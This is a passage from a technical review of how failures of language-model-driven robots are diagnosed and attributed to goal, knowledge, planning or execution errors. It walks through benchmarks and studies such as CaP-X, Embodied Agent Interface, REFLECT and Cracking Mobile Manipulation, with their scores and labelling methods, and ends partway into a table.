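Code as Policies has no equivalent of SayCan's affordance values. The only information about the robot's abilities is the set of functions in the prompt, and a listed function may still fail in the current situation. For example, the program will call `put_first_on_second` for a block even if someone has glued it to the table.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes every instruction is feasible, and that they cannot tell in advance whether a response will be correct. They expect building a house with the blocks to be difficult, for example, because the prompt contains no examples of complex three-dimensional structures. If a robot tried and failed, it might seem to have misunderstood the request, when in fact the engineers had never shown the model how to build such a structure.

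The robot can also answer questions about its behaviour, but these answers are weaker evidence than the stored values. In one example, a program moves the robot until the detector reports a banana. When a user asks why it stopped, the language model writes, "I stopped moving because I saw a banana." The model can reasonably infer this from the earlier code in its prompt, but it has no access to the image. It would have written the same reply if the detector had mistaken a yellow bowl for a banana.

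### Simulation results from 2022

Liang and colleagues measured success rates only in simulation, on a table with ten coloured blocks and ten coloured bowls. They compared their code-writing system with a language model that planned in ordinary sentences and with CLIPort, an end-to-end policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On multi-step tasks where both the instructions and details such as the object or the corner were new, the code-writing system succeeded in 80.0% of trials, the sentence planner in 64.0% and CLIPort in none.

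The language models are now several generations old, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest, but comparing the conditions still helps show where the failures came from. With familiar instructions, the code-writing system succeeded about as often without new details (97.2% of trials) as with them (97.6%). With new instructions, its success rate fell to 80.0%. The perception functions and primitives presumably stayed the same, so most of the extra failures probably arose in the written programs, although the new tasks may also have been harder to carry out.

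CLIPort's success rate fell from 78.8% to 36.8% when the details changed, and to zero when the instructions changed too. It produces no object name that an observer could check, so these figures don't show which kind of error it made. CLIPort did better than the code-writing system on spatial tasks with familiar instructions and details, succeeding in 97.3% of trials compared with 89.3%.

A smaller test in the appendix is closer to a repair test. Liang and colleagues gave the language model the correct object positions as text, so perception could not cause errors, and asked it 51 questions, such as which block is closest to the blue bowl. The model got 35% right when it answered directly, 58% when it reasoned step by step in words and 98% when it wrote code, so it had understood most of the questions it got wrong in words. Liang and colleagues attribute the failures in step-by-step reasoning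 to precise multi-step calculations, which Python does reliably.

### CaP-X takes the convenient functions away

When a language model can call a function like `put_first_on_second`, engineers have already written much of the code the task needs. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CaP-X* that earlier results therefore do not show how much of the success came from the model and how much from the engineers. They tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, ranging from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms. The tests were divided into tiers, which set the information and functions the model gets, with 100 trials per task in each tier. In the four tiers below, the model writes one program and cannot correct it.

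| Tier | Functions | Information about objects | Examples of how to use the functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level, such as "sample a grasp for the red cube" | True outlines and poses from the simulator | No |
| S2 | High-level | Estimates from camera images | No |
| S3 | Low-level, such as separate functions for outlining an object and computing joint angles | Estimates from camera images | Yes |
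| S4 | Low-level | Estimates from camera images | No |

The step from S2 to S1 is a repair test on perception because it replaces estimates with true values. If a model succeeds in 60 of 100 trials at S2 and 80 of 100 at S1, about 20 percentage points of its S2 failure rate depended on wrong estimates. But the model writes its programs separately in each tier, so the comparison can't show what caused any particular failure.

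Fu and colleagues call S1 an upper bound on reasoning that separates errors in the algorithm from errors in visual estimation. This claim is slightly too strong, because a cube can still slip out of the gripper when the program knows exactly where it is. In the example, the 20 failures that remain at S1 would include both slips and bad programs. Running a good program in the same tier would help to distinguish them. If that program succeeded in 95 of 100 trials, slips could explain only a few of the model's failures.

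Fu and colleagues had human programs for comparison. Seven of the researchers wrote them with the same functions as the models, and the programs succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average. This works as a repair test on the program itself, because if a model does much worse, the functions can't explain most of the gap. But the comparison favors the humans, because the models had a single attempt while the humans could run their programs, read the error messages and try again. That process took up to a day for simple tasks and two to three weeks for inserting a peg or passing an object between arms.

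In Fu and colleagues' charts, average success rates rise at every step from S4 to S1. No model matched the human programs at S4. Some of the drop at the lower tiers comes from code that doesn't run, which an error message reveals immediately. S3 replaces S2's high-level functions with low-level ones but also adds usage examples. These examples helped almost all the models, so the gap between S2 and S3 probably understates how much the high-level functions contributed.

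The same problem of assigning blame arises when a model learns from its results. Fu and colleagues also trained a small code-writing model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by reinforcement learning, with task success as the reward. They trained it at S1 because at S2 perception and control errors can make a correct program fail, and training would then penalise good code. After training, its success rate at S2 rose from 25% to 80% for lifting a cube and from 4% to 44% for stacking two.

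In one program from before this training, the model was asked to put a red cube on a green one. It looked up both positions, moved the gripper above the green cube and opened it, without ever picking up the red cube. An observer can see the missing step from the text alone, without running the program. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model seemed to "hallucinate" that it was already holding the cube, which would be a knowledge error, but it could equally have left out the step without believing it was done. A goal error is unlikely because the program has the right cubes in the right order. The program doesn't state what the gripper is holding, so we can't tell from it whether the model believed it had the cube.

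### Where engineers draw the interface

Fu and colleagues conclude that high-level functions raise success rates but hide failures in low-level reasoning. The functions also determine which component is blamed for a failure. Suppose a robot has to pick up a mug, and a mistake in converting camera coordinates to table coordinates sends the gripper 5 cm to the left. If engineers wrote the conversion inside a function called `pick_up`, an observer sees a correct call followed by a missed grasp and records a skill failure. If the language model wrote the conversion itself, the same mistake counts as a planner failure, even though the robot moves in exactly the same way.

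For one of the real robots in CaP-X, Fu and colleagues gave the language models ready-made functions for converting between coordinate systems. Without these functions, the models almost always wrote their own and sometimes made mistakes. An engineer could therefore reduce the planner's share of the errors by adding a few lines to the function library, without improving the model.

Low-level functions produce a more detailed record. In some LIBERO-PRO tests, which simulate household tasks, the robot had to find a can of alphabet soup. The program prompted an image-segmentation model, which outlines objects in a picture, with "alphabet soup can", but the model often outlined the can of tomato sauce instead. The program's request is correct and the outline is wrong, so this is a knowledge error. If the program had called a single function, `pick_up("alphabet soup can")`, an observer would see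 only the right name and the wrong can in the gripper, and could not tell whether the robot had misidentified the can or knocked against the one next to it.

LIBERO-PRO also shows that a readable record does not make it easy to count failures by cause. When Fu and colleagues swapped the objects' starting positions, their best system completed the soup task in only one of 50 trials. Besides the confusion between cans, they report that the gripper often approached at an angle and knocked over other objects on the way. They don't say how many failures each problem caused.

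A more detailed record does not always give more information about control. Some low-level functions in CaP-X return very little information. `close_gripper` returns nothing, so the program can't use it to check whether the gripper is holding anything. `solve_ik` computes the joint angles that should bring the hand to a given position, but the published code doesn't explicitly check that they do. If the position is out of reach, the program may continue with angles that take the hand somewhere else. An engineer could make both failures visible by having the functions return the gripper's width and the remaining distance to the target.

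How researchers divide a task into stages has a similar effect. In one simulated task, a wheeled robot had to find a radio and pick it up. Fu and colleagues counted the drive as successful if the robot came within 1 metre of the radio. The human-written program managed this in 88% of 25 trials but picked up the radio in only 36%. Fu and colleagues explain that the robot often drove so close that it lost sight of the radio or something blocked its view. The 1-metre rule counted these faulty approaches as successes, which made the failures look like a problem with grasping. CaP-Agent0, a system they built to correct itself during a task, reached the radio slightly less often, in 80% of trials, but it moved back to get a better view when necessary and picked up the radio in 56%.

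### Repairing a program from its execution trace

CaP-X has further tiers in which the model can run a program, read the output and write another without resetting the scene. In the simplest tier, M1, the model sees only printed text and error messages. This was enough to improve most models. The successful ones in effect extended the record themselves, by adding lines to print the positions of objects or by comparing the heights of two cubes to check whether one was on top of the other.

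In one trial, the robot failed to pick up a red cube. The log contained two positions for the cube, one from the function that locates objects and one from the function that suggests grasps. They were about 65 cm apart, and the suggested grasp was close to the robot's own base. From these positions, the model concluded that the grasp was invalid and wrote a new program that used the cube's position whenever a suggested grasp was within 20 cm of the base. This attribution is convincing because the two positions should have nearly matched. But the fix works around the fault without explaining why the grasp function returned a point near the base, and the new program would still use a wrong grasp 30 cm from the base.

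Fu and colleagues found that the models did worse when given the current camera image after each program than with printed output alone. They did better when a second model compared the images from before and after the program and described the change in words. Like the success detector in Inner Monologue, this second model can be wrong.

CaP-Agent0 uses these descriptions with low-level functions. It also has nine helper functions, collected from programs that had worked, and combines several candidate programs into one. It matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. A version using three language models averaged 68.3% over all seven, with 97% for lifting a cube, 20% for passing an object between two arms and 0% for inserting a peg. The human programs averaged 88.5%. If that average covers all seven tasks, none of them can have scored zero, because a single zero would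 limit the average to about 86%. The peg can then be inserted with these functions at least some of the time, so the 0% is more likely to be the program's fault than the arm's.

Fu and colleagues noticed that CaP-Agent0 sometimes wrongly concluded that it had finished. They tried a prompt that told the model to act as an experienced debugger, distrust printed output and look for explicit evidence of each step. The average fell slightly, to 65.4%. Asking for more careful attribution evidently did not make up for missing information.

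*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) applies repeated code repair to real robots. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 writes a program for a two-armed robot, runs it, inspects the result and revises the code. It can also ask a person to guide the arms through the task, or build a simulation to test an idea. The program is final after at most ten human-assisted resets of the scene. The final programs for eight tasks, such as packing shoes into a box, succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%) with no person or language model involved during execution.

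A fixed program makes failures somewhat easier to trace, because differences between trials must come from the scene, the sensors or the movement. The program may still be at fault if its rules don't cover a situation that comes up in only some trials. *ACE-CaP-0* reports how many of the 19 failed trials occurred in each task, including five in packing bread, but not what caused them.

*ACE-CaP-0* notes that an agent may understand where its program failed and still have no workable alternative. In a charger-plugging task, the program developed with only written advice succeeded in 60% of trials, while the one developed with both written advice and demonstrations on the robot's own arms succeeded in 86.7%. The demonstrations seem to have given the agent information that its failed attempts did not. But the team developed only one program under each condition, so some of the difference may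 be chance. The results also don't show how much execution traces helped, since all the agents could inspect their failures.

One of the charger programs failed in every trial, and the trace shows where it failed but not why. The agent had refined the program in simulation before transferring it to the robot, where it failed to grasp the plug. *ACE-CaP-0* suggests that the program relied on images and depth readings that were cleaner in simulation than on the real robot, whose depth sensor has blind areas at close range. This explanation is plausible, and it could be tested by giving the same program the plug's true position on the real table, but the paper reports no such test.

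In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that robot programs use the output of perception functions without checking it, so an error in the middle of a long task becomes visible only at the end. They are promoting a rival system with explicit checks, and their criticism is not true of every program. In one CaP-X trial, the model wrote code to estimate a red cube's height after the lift and try again if the estimate was below 15 cm. But the criticism still partly applies, because the check located the cube with the same segmentation model as the grasp. If the segmentation model had outlined a red cup both times, the robot could have lifted the cup and recorded a success.

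A check written by the language model can repeat the model's misreading of the request. If the model takes "sea-colored" to mean green, it will probably also check whether the green block is in the red bowl. The check then passes, the agent attempts no repair, and the log shows a correctly executed movement followed by a confirmation. Retrying would help with a bad grasp or a missed detection, but catching this error requires a check based on someone else's reading of the instruction.

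## Embodied Agent Interface and the separate test of goal interpretation

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) checks a language model's reading of an instruction against a goal that people wrote down beforehand. The benchmark scores goal interpretation separately from planning and from knowledge of what actions do, so it comes closer than SayCan or Code as Policies to distinguishing goal errors from knowledge errors.

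Li and colleagues tested 18 language models on household tasks in two simulators, using 100 instructions from BEHAVIOR and 338 from VirtualHome. The reference plans average 14.6 steps in BEHAVIOR and 8.8 in VirtualHome. The models received a written description of the scene and no camera images.

### A dirty refrigerator in four modules

The instruction in one BEHAVIOR task is to clean some trays, a bowl and the refrigerator with a rag, then leave the rag next to the sink. The scene description lists numbered objects and true-or-false facts about them, such as whether `fridge.97` is stained. Embodied Agent Interface divides the work into four modules.

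| Module | What the model receives | What it writes, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | The instruction and the initial scene | Final conditions: the refrigerator is not stained, the rag is next to the sink |
| Subgoal decomposition | The initial scene and the correct goal | States in order: rag next to sink, sink on, rag soaked, sink off, refrigerator open, refrigerator not stained |
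| Action sequencing | The initial scene, the correct goal and the available actions | Commands: grasp the rag, place it next to the sink, turn on the sink, soak the rag, turn off the sink, open the refrigerator, clean it |
| Transition modeling | The scene, the correct goal and the name of an action, such as "soak" | Preconditions (the robot is holding the rag and is next to the sink, and the sink is on) and the effect (the rag is soaked) |

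The goals are formulas in a simplified linear temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and in what order. The models write goals of the form

g = a₁ then … then aₖ then (p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₗ)

where each a is an action the robot must perform and each p is a condition on the final scene. The refrigerator task needs only conditions. Petting a cat needs an action, because it leaves no lasting change for the simulator to check.

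In the refrigerator example, the plan puts the rag down next to the sink and then soaks it, but the rule for "soak" requires the robot to be holding the rag. Li and colleagues show the plan running successfully, so they presumably simplified either the plan or the rule for illustration. If the simulator enforced the printed rule, it would record a planning error.

### Correct inputs for every module

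In an ordinary modular stack, a planner that receives a wrong goal writes a bad plan, and an observer may blame the planner. Embodied Agent Interface starts the planning modules from the annotated goal, even if the same model got that goal wrong in the interpretation test. Standard software handles the remaining work. For subgoal decomposition, a search program finds actions that lead from each state to the next, and the benchmark keeps the best-scoring sequence. For transition modeling, a conventional planner uses the model's rules to try to find a plan that reaches the goal.

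This is in effect a repair test done in advance, with everything except one module correct by construction (the S1 tier in CaP-X does this for perception only). The model's earlier answers are never used, so an error can't come from an earlier module.

The correct inputs also prevent some errors that an observer would want to find. The goal-interpretation prompt for BEHAVIOR lists only the objects involved in the task, not everything in the room. For "bring me a cola", the list would probably leave out a can of lemonade next to the cola, so the model would have little chance of choosing the wrong can. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model would target the right object in a crowded kitchen.

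### What the error labels mean

The benchmark first rejects output it can't parse, names that don't exist in the simulator (hallucinations) and actions with the wrong number of objects. It then checks each action in a fixed order. If the object doesn't permit the action, the label is "affordance error". If the action's effect is already true, the label is "additional step". If a precondition is false, the label is "missing step" when the precondition was never true during the run and "wrong order" when it was true earlier.

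| Label | Example | Kind of error in this reference's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, extra or missing goal condition | The chicken goes on the table, not on a plate | Goal error |
| Hallucination | A "pour" action that the robot doesn't have | Knowledge error about the scene or the robot |
| Affordance error | Opening a shelf | Knowledge error about an object |
| Additional step | Turning on a light that is already on | Knowledge error about the current state |
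| Missing step | Releasing a book that the robot never grasped | Knowledge error about preconditions, or an oversight |
| Wrong order | Putting down the soap before using it to clean a cabinet | Knowledge error about preconditions, or an oversight |

An oversight doesn't fit any of the three kinds of error. A model might correctly write in the transition test that the refrigerator must be open before the robot can take food out, but then omit the opening step from its plan. An observer would have to compare the two answers for the same task before calling the missing step a knowledge error.

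None of the labels covers capability errors, and in the standard test every valid action works. An affordance error here means that an object doesn't allow an action at all, whereas SayCan's affordance value estimates whether the robot's skill would succeed.

Li and colleagues ran a side experiment in which each of GPT-4o's actions had a 10% chance of failing. The model reached the goal in 15% of trials with a single plan, and in 55% when it could replan up to three times. The error labels would be unreliable in this setting. For example, if a plan tells the robot to grasp a book and then release it, and the grasp fails, the release would count as a "missing step" under the rules above because the robot never held the book, even though the plan included the grasp.

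### Scores from 2024

The table gives three models' scores in percent, with BEHAVIOR first and VirtualHome second.

| Module and measure | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation, F1 | 79.2 / 36.5 | 82.7 / 33.0 | 81.6 / 42.7 |
| Subgoal decomposition, tasks completed | 49.0 / 87.6 | 39.0 / 89.1 | 57.0 / 89.4 |
| Action sequencing, tasks completed | 47.0 / 71.5 | 60.0 / 76.1 | 81.0 / 65.2 |
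| Transition modeling, F1 | 60.9 / 46.7 | 67.9 / 48.9 | 69.5 / 48.0 |
| Transition modeling, planner finds a plan | 67.0 / 68.2 | 82.0 / 80.5 | 89.0 / 72.4 |

Some figures vary slightly within the paper. For example, it also gives o1-preview's subgoal score on BEHAVIOR as 60%.

F1 combines precision, the share of the model's conditions that match the annotation, with recall, the share of annotated conditions that the model wrote: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). On VirtualHome, GPT-4o had a recall of 59.1% but a precision of only 26.4%, so its low F1 came mainly from extra conditions. For a task called "Drink", it listed an open freezer and water inside a glass among the final conditions. A robot that followed this list would make a goal error by leaving the freezer open. But the model may only have listed steps of its plan as goal conditions. Li and colleagues suspect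 that intermediate reasoning ended up in the answer.

Models also left conditions out. For "serve a meal", every model's goal put the chicken on the table, whereas the annotation puts it on a plate and the plate on the table. People say "put the chicken on the table" and expect a plate, but a planner that follows the formal condition could serve the chicken without one.

F1 scores goal interpretation by individual condition, so a model with an F1 of about 80% may have fully understood far fewer than 80% of the instructions. BEHAVIOR tasks have 6.7 conditions on average, and GPT-4o's recall on them was 82.2%. If its omissions were independent, it would have listed every condition in only about 27% of tasks (0.822^6.7). The planning scores count whole tasks, so they can't be compared directly with F1.

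Given the correct goal, GPT-4o failed at action sequencing in 53 of the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks. In 47 of these, the plan couldn't run to the end, 36 times because of a missing step. The other six plans ran to the end without achieving the goal. The newer o1-preview failed in only 19 tasks, but ten of those plans ran to the end. As models make fewer mistakes about preconditions, a larger share of their failures may look like competent pursuit of a different goal, even when the prompt contains the correct one.

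For transition modeling, the planner score is weak evidence of knowledge. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest planner score on VirtualHome, 91.9%, but an F1 of only 34.1%, well below GPT-4o's 46.7%. The planner only has to find a plan under the model's rules, which is easier when the model omits preconditions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a plan may not work in the environment.

Embodied Agent Interface also reports a case in which correct rules for walking and switching on prevented the planner from finding a plan when they were combined with GPT-4o's rule for plugging something in. Rules written by one model may fit together even when they are wrong, so correcting only some of them can make the planner fail. In a repair test, a correct rule could therefore look like the cause of the failure.

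### Later scores and the annotators' reading

*NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public competition on the benchmark. The competition had 58 teams and a hidden test set of 4,745 instructions, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. The table shows scores for the winning team, AxisTilted2, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any preparation for the task, again with BEHAVIOR first.

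| Module and measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | AxisTilted2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation, F1 | 85.4 / 37.8 | 99.6 / 65.4 |
| Subgoal decomposition, tasks completed | 59.0 / 71.3 | 97.0 / 78.7 |
| Action sequencing, tasks completed | 72.0 / 67.6 | 98.0 / 82.6 |
| Transition modeling, F1 | 58.1 / 45.1 | 100.0 / 100.0 |

The AxisTilted2 team had a language model draft answers, ran them through the official evaluator and gave the model the error messages so it could correct them, for up to eight rounds. The team then trained smaller models on the corrected answers. One with only 0.6 billion parameters achieved near-perfect scores on BEHAVIOR. These scores show that a small model can learn one simulator's rules and its annotators' conventions, but they don't show that it would know what to do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

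The winners' lowest score was for goal interpretation on VirtualHome, and part of the problem may be ambiguous instructions. Another team, CtrlAct, gave the example of "wash clothes", which could mean that the clothes must end up clean or only that the washing must take place. A model whose reading differs from the annotator's gets a lower score, even though its reading is reasonable. So the goal score measures agreement with the annotator, which is not quite the same as understanding the user.

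*ReCAPA* (2026) reports a goal F1 of 84.8% and a task completion rate of 77.0% in action sequencing, apparently on BEHAVIOR. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) tested two seven-billion-parameter models on VirtualHome, where task success in action sequencing ranged from 14.4% to 35.7%. The organisers have announced another competition, Embodied Agent Interface's *EAI Challenge @ CVPR 2026*, but its leaderboard had no entries before the competition began.

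A goal can match the annotation perfectly and still miss what the user wanted. If the annotated conditions cover only stains and the rag, a robot that empties the refrigerator, cleans it and leaves the milk on the counter has succeeded at the task. Some omissions are unavoidable because Li and colleagues did not implement the notation's operator for conditions that must hold throughout a task. A goal can therefore require the milk to be back in the refrigerator at the end, but not to stay cold the whole time.

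### Errors that pass from the goal to the plan

Li and colleagues also chained the modules for 15 of the models on BEHAVIOR, so that each model planned from its own formal goal rather than the annotated one. Success in action sequencing fell for all 15. GPT-4o completed 42% of tasks, down from 47%, although the share of its plans that could run to the end rose from 53% to 55%. The number of plans that ran to the end but missed the annotated goal therefore rose from 6 to 13. One would expect this pattern from goal errors, since the model was planning competently for the wrong conditions.

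Claude 3 Opus, by contrast, lost five percentage points on both measures, so the number of its plans that ran but missed the goal didn't change. Llama 3 8B fell from 10% to zero, and hallucinations in its plans rose from 15% to 25%. If a formal goal names an object that doesn't exist, the plan is likely to name it too. Someone who reads only the plan would then record a knowledge error in the planner, although the mistake began in goal interpretation.

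The same comparison also shows how many failures can be repaired by correcting the goal. Replacing GPT-4o's own goals with the annotated ones reduced its failures from 58 to 53, so most of them did not depend on how it had read the instruction. The result also suggests that its omissions were not independent. If GPT-4o had listed every condition in only 27% of tasks, it could hardly have completed 42% unless its plans often met conditions it had left out. In subgoal decomposition, using its own goals instead of the annotated ones lowered its success by more, from 48% to 38%.

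### The stated goal and the goal behind a plan

In the chained test, an observer can see the formal goal because the researchers put it in the planning prompt. The planners in SayCan and Code as Policies plan directly from the instruction without writing a formal goal. An engineer could ask the same language model, in a separate prompt, which final conditions the instruction calls for. But a correct answer wouldn't prove that the model uses the same goal when it later writes the plan.

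Suppose the model correctly writes that the cola should end up on the user's table, but the planning prompt contains several examples about lemonade, and the model's plan says "pick up the lemonade". An observer who trusts the stated goal would conclude that the robot had confused the two cans, although the planner had targeted lemonade from the start. The stated goal can also be wrong when the plan is right. A model that lists an open freezer as a final condition may still close the freezer when it plans. VLAs that write out a subtask before they move also raise the question of whether the stated goal is the one the robot acts on.

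Even when the prompt states the correct goal, the cause of a failure can remain unclear. Ten of o1-preview's plans ran to the end but still failed. The model may have forgotten a condition, misjudged what an action would do or planned a more familiar version of the task, and the success scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

The benchmark's simulators could support a more direct test. A researcher would have the model write a plan from the instruction alone and state the formal goal separately. The test needs tasks where the stated goal differs from the annotation, because only then can the plan's final scene match one and not the other. If the plan leaves the freezer open in tasks where the stated goal lists an open freezer, and closes it in similar tasks where the stated goal doesn't, the model probably interpreted the instruction the same way when it wrote the plan and when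 it stated the goal.

The researcher could also edit the written goal before the model plans from it. In the refrigerator task, the edited goal might require the rag to be on the table instead of next to the sink. If the plan still leaves the rag by the sink, the written goal doesn't control that part of the plan. If the plan puts the rag on the table, the model can follow a goal it is given, but it might still use a different goal when it plans from the instruction alone.

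## Tracing long mobile-manipulation failures to their first unrecovered error

In Embodied Agent Interface, every valid action succeeds and each module starts from correct inputs. Neither is true of a robot that drives around a kitchen for several minutes, and the failure an observer notices at the end may have begun much earlier. If the pot isn't on the right burner, the robot may have dropped it on the way or parked too far from the stove, or the planner may have named the wrong burner. Often more than one thing went wrong, so assigning the failure to a single cause requires a rule for choosing among the errors, and different rules can give different answers.

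### REFLECT and the dropped pot

In *REFLECT*, Liu, Bahety and Song (2023) gave a language model a written summary of a failed run and asked it to explain the failure. The summary has three levels. At the lowest, software detects the objects in each camera image, places them in a 3D map and works out their spatial relations. For example, it counts one object as "inside" another if more than half of its points fall within the other's outline. It also labels sounds, such as running water. The middle level keeps only the moments when something changed and describes each in a line of text. The top level keeps only what the robot observed at the end of each step in its plan.

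The language model, GPT-4, answers yes or no when asked whether each step achieved its result. After a "no", it reads the middle-level lines up to that moment and explains what happened. If every answer is "yes" but the task still failed, it compares the plan with the final scene and looks for a mistake in the plan. The method therefore classifies a failure as an execution failure if any step didn't do what the plan said, and as a planning failure otherwise.

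In one run, the robot tried to put a pot of water on the stove at 0:44 with nothing in its gripper. The entry for 0:36 included an empty gripper and the sound of something dropping, and GPT-4 correctly traced the failure to that moment. The top-level record alone would have shown that the gripper was empty, but not when or how the robot lost the pot.

The division between planning and execution failures is less reliable than this explanation. In another run, the robot put the pot on the fourth burner and turned on the second. The plan specified only "stove burner", so both steps passed their checks and GPT-4 looked for the mistake in the plan. If the plan had specified "turn on the fourth burner", the check would have failed, and the same movement would have counted as an execution failure. Conversely, if a plan omits opening the fridge before taking out an egg, the check fails at "pick up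 egg" and the method analyses the planning mistake as an execution failure. GPT-4 may still explain correctly that the fridge was closed.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on RoboFail, their dataset of 130 failures. They produced 100 of these by manually inserting faults in a simulated kitchen. For the other 30, a person steered a real robot arm through a plan by remote control.

| Failures | Explanations that people judged correct | Failure times located correctly |
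|---|---|---|
| Simulation, execution | 88.4% | 96.0% |
| Simulation, planning | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Real arm, execution | 68.8% | 93.8% |
| Real arm, planning | 78.6% | 78.6% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since newer language models would probably interpret the summaries better. They also rest on few cases. The percentages for the real arm are consistent with 16 execution failures and 14 planning failures. Removing sound lowered the share of correct explanations for execution failures from 68.8% to 50.0%, which would be a difference of three episodes. In simulation, the method received correct object detections.

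The researchers knew the cause of each failure in RoboFail because they had arranged it, which is a rare advantage. But the faults are probably clearer than those a robot produces by itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries are less useful for low-level control failures because they don't describe the movement in enough detail.

A language model then wrote a plan for finishing the task. In simulation, these plans corrected 79.1% of the execution failures when the model had the explanation and 41.9% when it didn't. The explanations evidently helped, but a correction can succeed even when the explanation is wrong about the cause. For example, picking up the pot again works whether the gripper slipped or something knocked the pot loose.

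### From 80% on single tasks to 19% on long ones

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out to diagnose failures that arose as the robot worked, rather than failures inserted on purpose. It uses 20 simulated kitchen tasks with 2 to 15 subtasks each, such as taking bread from a cabinet, putting it in a basket and carrying the basket to another counter. The planner, a language model called Kimi K3, gives a short instruction to a VLA, which acts for 350 control steps. The planner then looks at the new camera images and decides whether to continue, try again or move on. The same VLA drives the base and moves the arm.

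The VLA succeeded on 80% of single tasks, but the whole system completed only 19 of 100 long ones. The accumulation of failures over a long task explains only part of the drop. If each subtask succeeded independently 80% of the time, a task with four subtasks would succeed in 0.8⁴ = 41% of runs, and the average over all 20 tasks would also be 41%. The planner can retry failed subtasks, so the actual rate should be even higher. Some of the difference presumably arises between subtasks, for example when the robot stops driving in a place that makes the next grasp difficult.

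Wang and colleagues gave each of the 81 failed episodes one primary label. Reviewers used the video, the planner's history and the simulator's record of every object's position. They ignored an error if the robot completed the affected subtask within the next three replanning attempts, each consisting of a new decision, an executed action and a new observation. They also ignored errors that the robot corrected later. Of the remaining errors that kept the robot from completing the task, they chose the earliest. The three-attempt limit therefore seems to make little difference, and the rule amounts to finding the earliest error that the robot never corrected.

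Each failure is classified by the first error the robot doesn't recover from. If the gripper closes on nothing and the robot later tries to place the bread it failed to pick up in the basket, that is a grasping failure. If the first grasp fails but a second works, and the robot then misses the placement, that is a placement failure. If the robot parks too far away and never moves closer, the missed grasps that follow count as a failure of base position. Of the 81 failures, 17 (21.0%) were in planning, 21 (25.9%) in navigation and base position, and 43 (53.1%) in manipulation.

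Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed labels in three separate runs per episode, and people checked them. In a random sample of 30 failures, three reviewers chose the same category in 26. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.86:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of reviewer pairs who agree, averaged over the episodes, and Pₑ is the share expected if reviewers assigned the categories at random in the same overall proportions. If the reviewers split two to one on the other four episodes, P is about 0.91 and Pₑ about 0.38, which together give the reported value.

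This is good evidence that people can apply the rule consistently, but it doesn't show that the rule finds the cause. Suppose the robot parks badly and then misses a cup it would have missed from anywhere. Three careful reviewers would all label this a failure of base position, even though moving the robot closer would not have helped. Wang and colleagues also don't say whether the reviewers in this check had seen the Codex suggestions. If they had, the suggestions could account for some of the agreement.

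In a further check, three reviewers used more detailed labels without knowing which version of the system they were watching. All three agreed in 24 of 30 cases, and the majority label matched the original in 27, so knowing the version probably didn't bias the original labels much.

### Testing the labels by fixing one kind of error

If the labels identify causes, the episodes that a planning aid fixes should mostly be those labelled as planning failures. Wang and colleagues added four aids one at a time, without changing the VLA, and ran the same 100 starting scenes after each addition.

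The first of the aids was a set of skill cards. Each card summarizes a demonstration of a similar task, with the order of its subtasks and signs that each subtask is complete. The second was a visual memory, which the planner can query to find where the robot last saw the basket. Base adjustment measures the distance to the target and moves the robot closer if the target is more than 75 cm away. Gripper adjustment estimates the target's position from camera and depth data and shifts the gripper by up to 30 cm.

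| Aid added | Successes out of 100 | New successes, by previous label | New failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | | |
| Skill cards | 25 | 8: 5 planning, 1 navigation, 2 manipulation | 2 |
| Visual memory | 29 | 7: 4 planning, 1 navigation, 2 manipulation | 3 |
| Base adjustment | 40 | 15: 11 navigation, 4 manipulation | 4 |
| Gripper adjustment | 47 | 10: 1 navigation, 9 manipulation | 3 |

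An aid makes a correct output more likely but doesn't supply one, so these are not strict repair tests. For example, a planner given a skill card can still choose the wrong bowl.

Seventeen failures were labeled as planning failures, so a perfect planner could raise the number of successes from 19 to at most 36. It would reach 36 only if nothing else would have gone wrong in those 17 episodes. The two planning aids together raised the number to 29, which is within the limit. But only nine of the 15 new successes had previously been labeled as planning failures, so the number of successes alone doesn't confirm the labels.

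A more realistic prediction allows for later errors. Suppose every episode has to get through planning, then navigation, then manipulation. In the original test, 83 of 100 episodes had no planning label, 62 of those had no navigation label either, and 19 of those succeeded:

83/100 × 62/83 × 19/62 = 0.19

If planning never failed and the other two rates stayed the same, success would rise only to 62/83 × 19/62 = 23%. If navigation never failed either, it would rise to 31%. The observed success rate with the planning aids was 29%, higher than the 23% calculated for perfect planning. After base adjustment it was 40%, higher than the 31% calculated for perfect planning and navigation.

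With only 100 episodes, gaps of six and nine percentage points could be partly chance, and real errors don't always occur in this order. Still, such gaps would be expected if the aids also prevented errors that reviewers had assigned to manipulation. Four of the episodes that base adjustment rescued had been labeled as manipulation errors. Reviewers may have failed to recognize a poor parking position as the cause, or a better position may have made up for a weak grasp.

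Some of the new successes were probably luck. Across the four steps, 12 successful episodes turned into failures, although the aids were meant to help. Outcomes evidently vary between runs for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, and this variation must sometimes turn failures into successes too.

Base adjustment provides the strongest support for the labels. Navigation failures made up about a quarter of the original failures but 11 of the 15 episodes that this aid rescued. The planning aids provide weaker support, since planning failures made up about a fifth of the original failures and nine of the 15 episodes rescued. Gripper adjustment is weak evidence for the labels even though it has the closest match, with manipulation failures making up nine of the ten episodes rescued. Manipulation failures were 47 of the 53 failures remaining in the finished system, so an aid that rescued episodes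 at random would have produced a similar match.

Wang and colleagues also compare each episode's original outcome with its outcome in the finished system.

| Original outcome | Episodes | Success | Planning failure | Navigation failure | Manipulation failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
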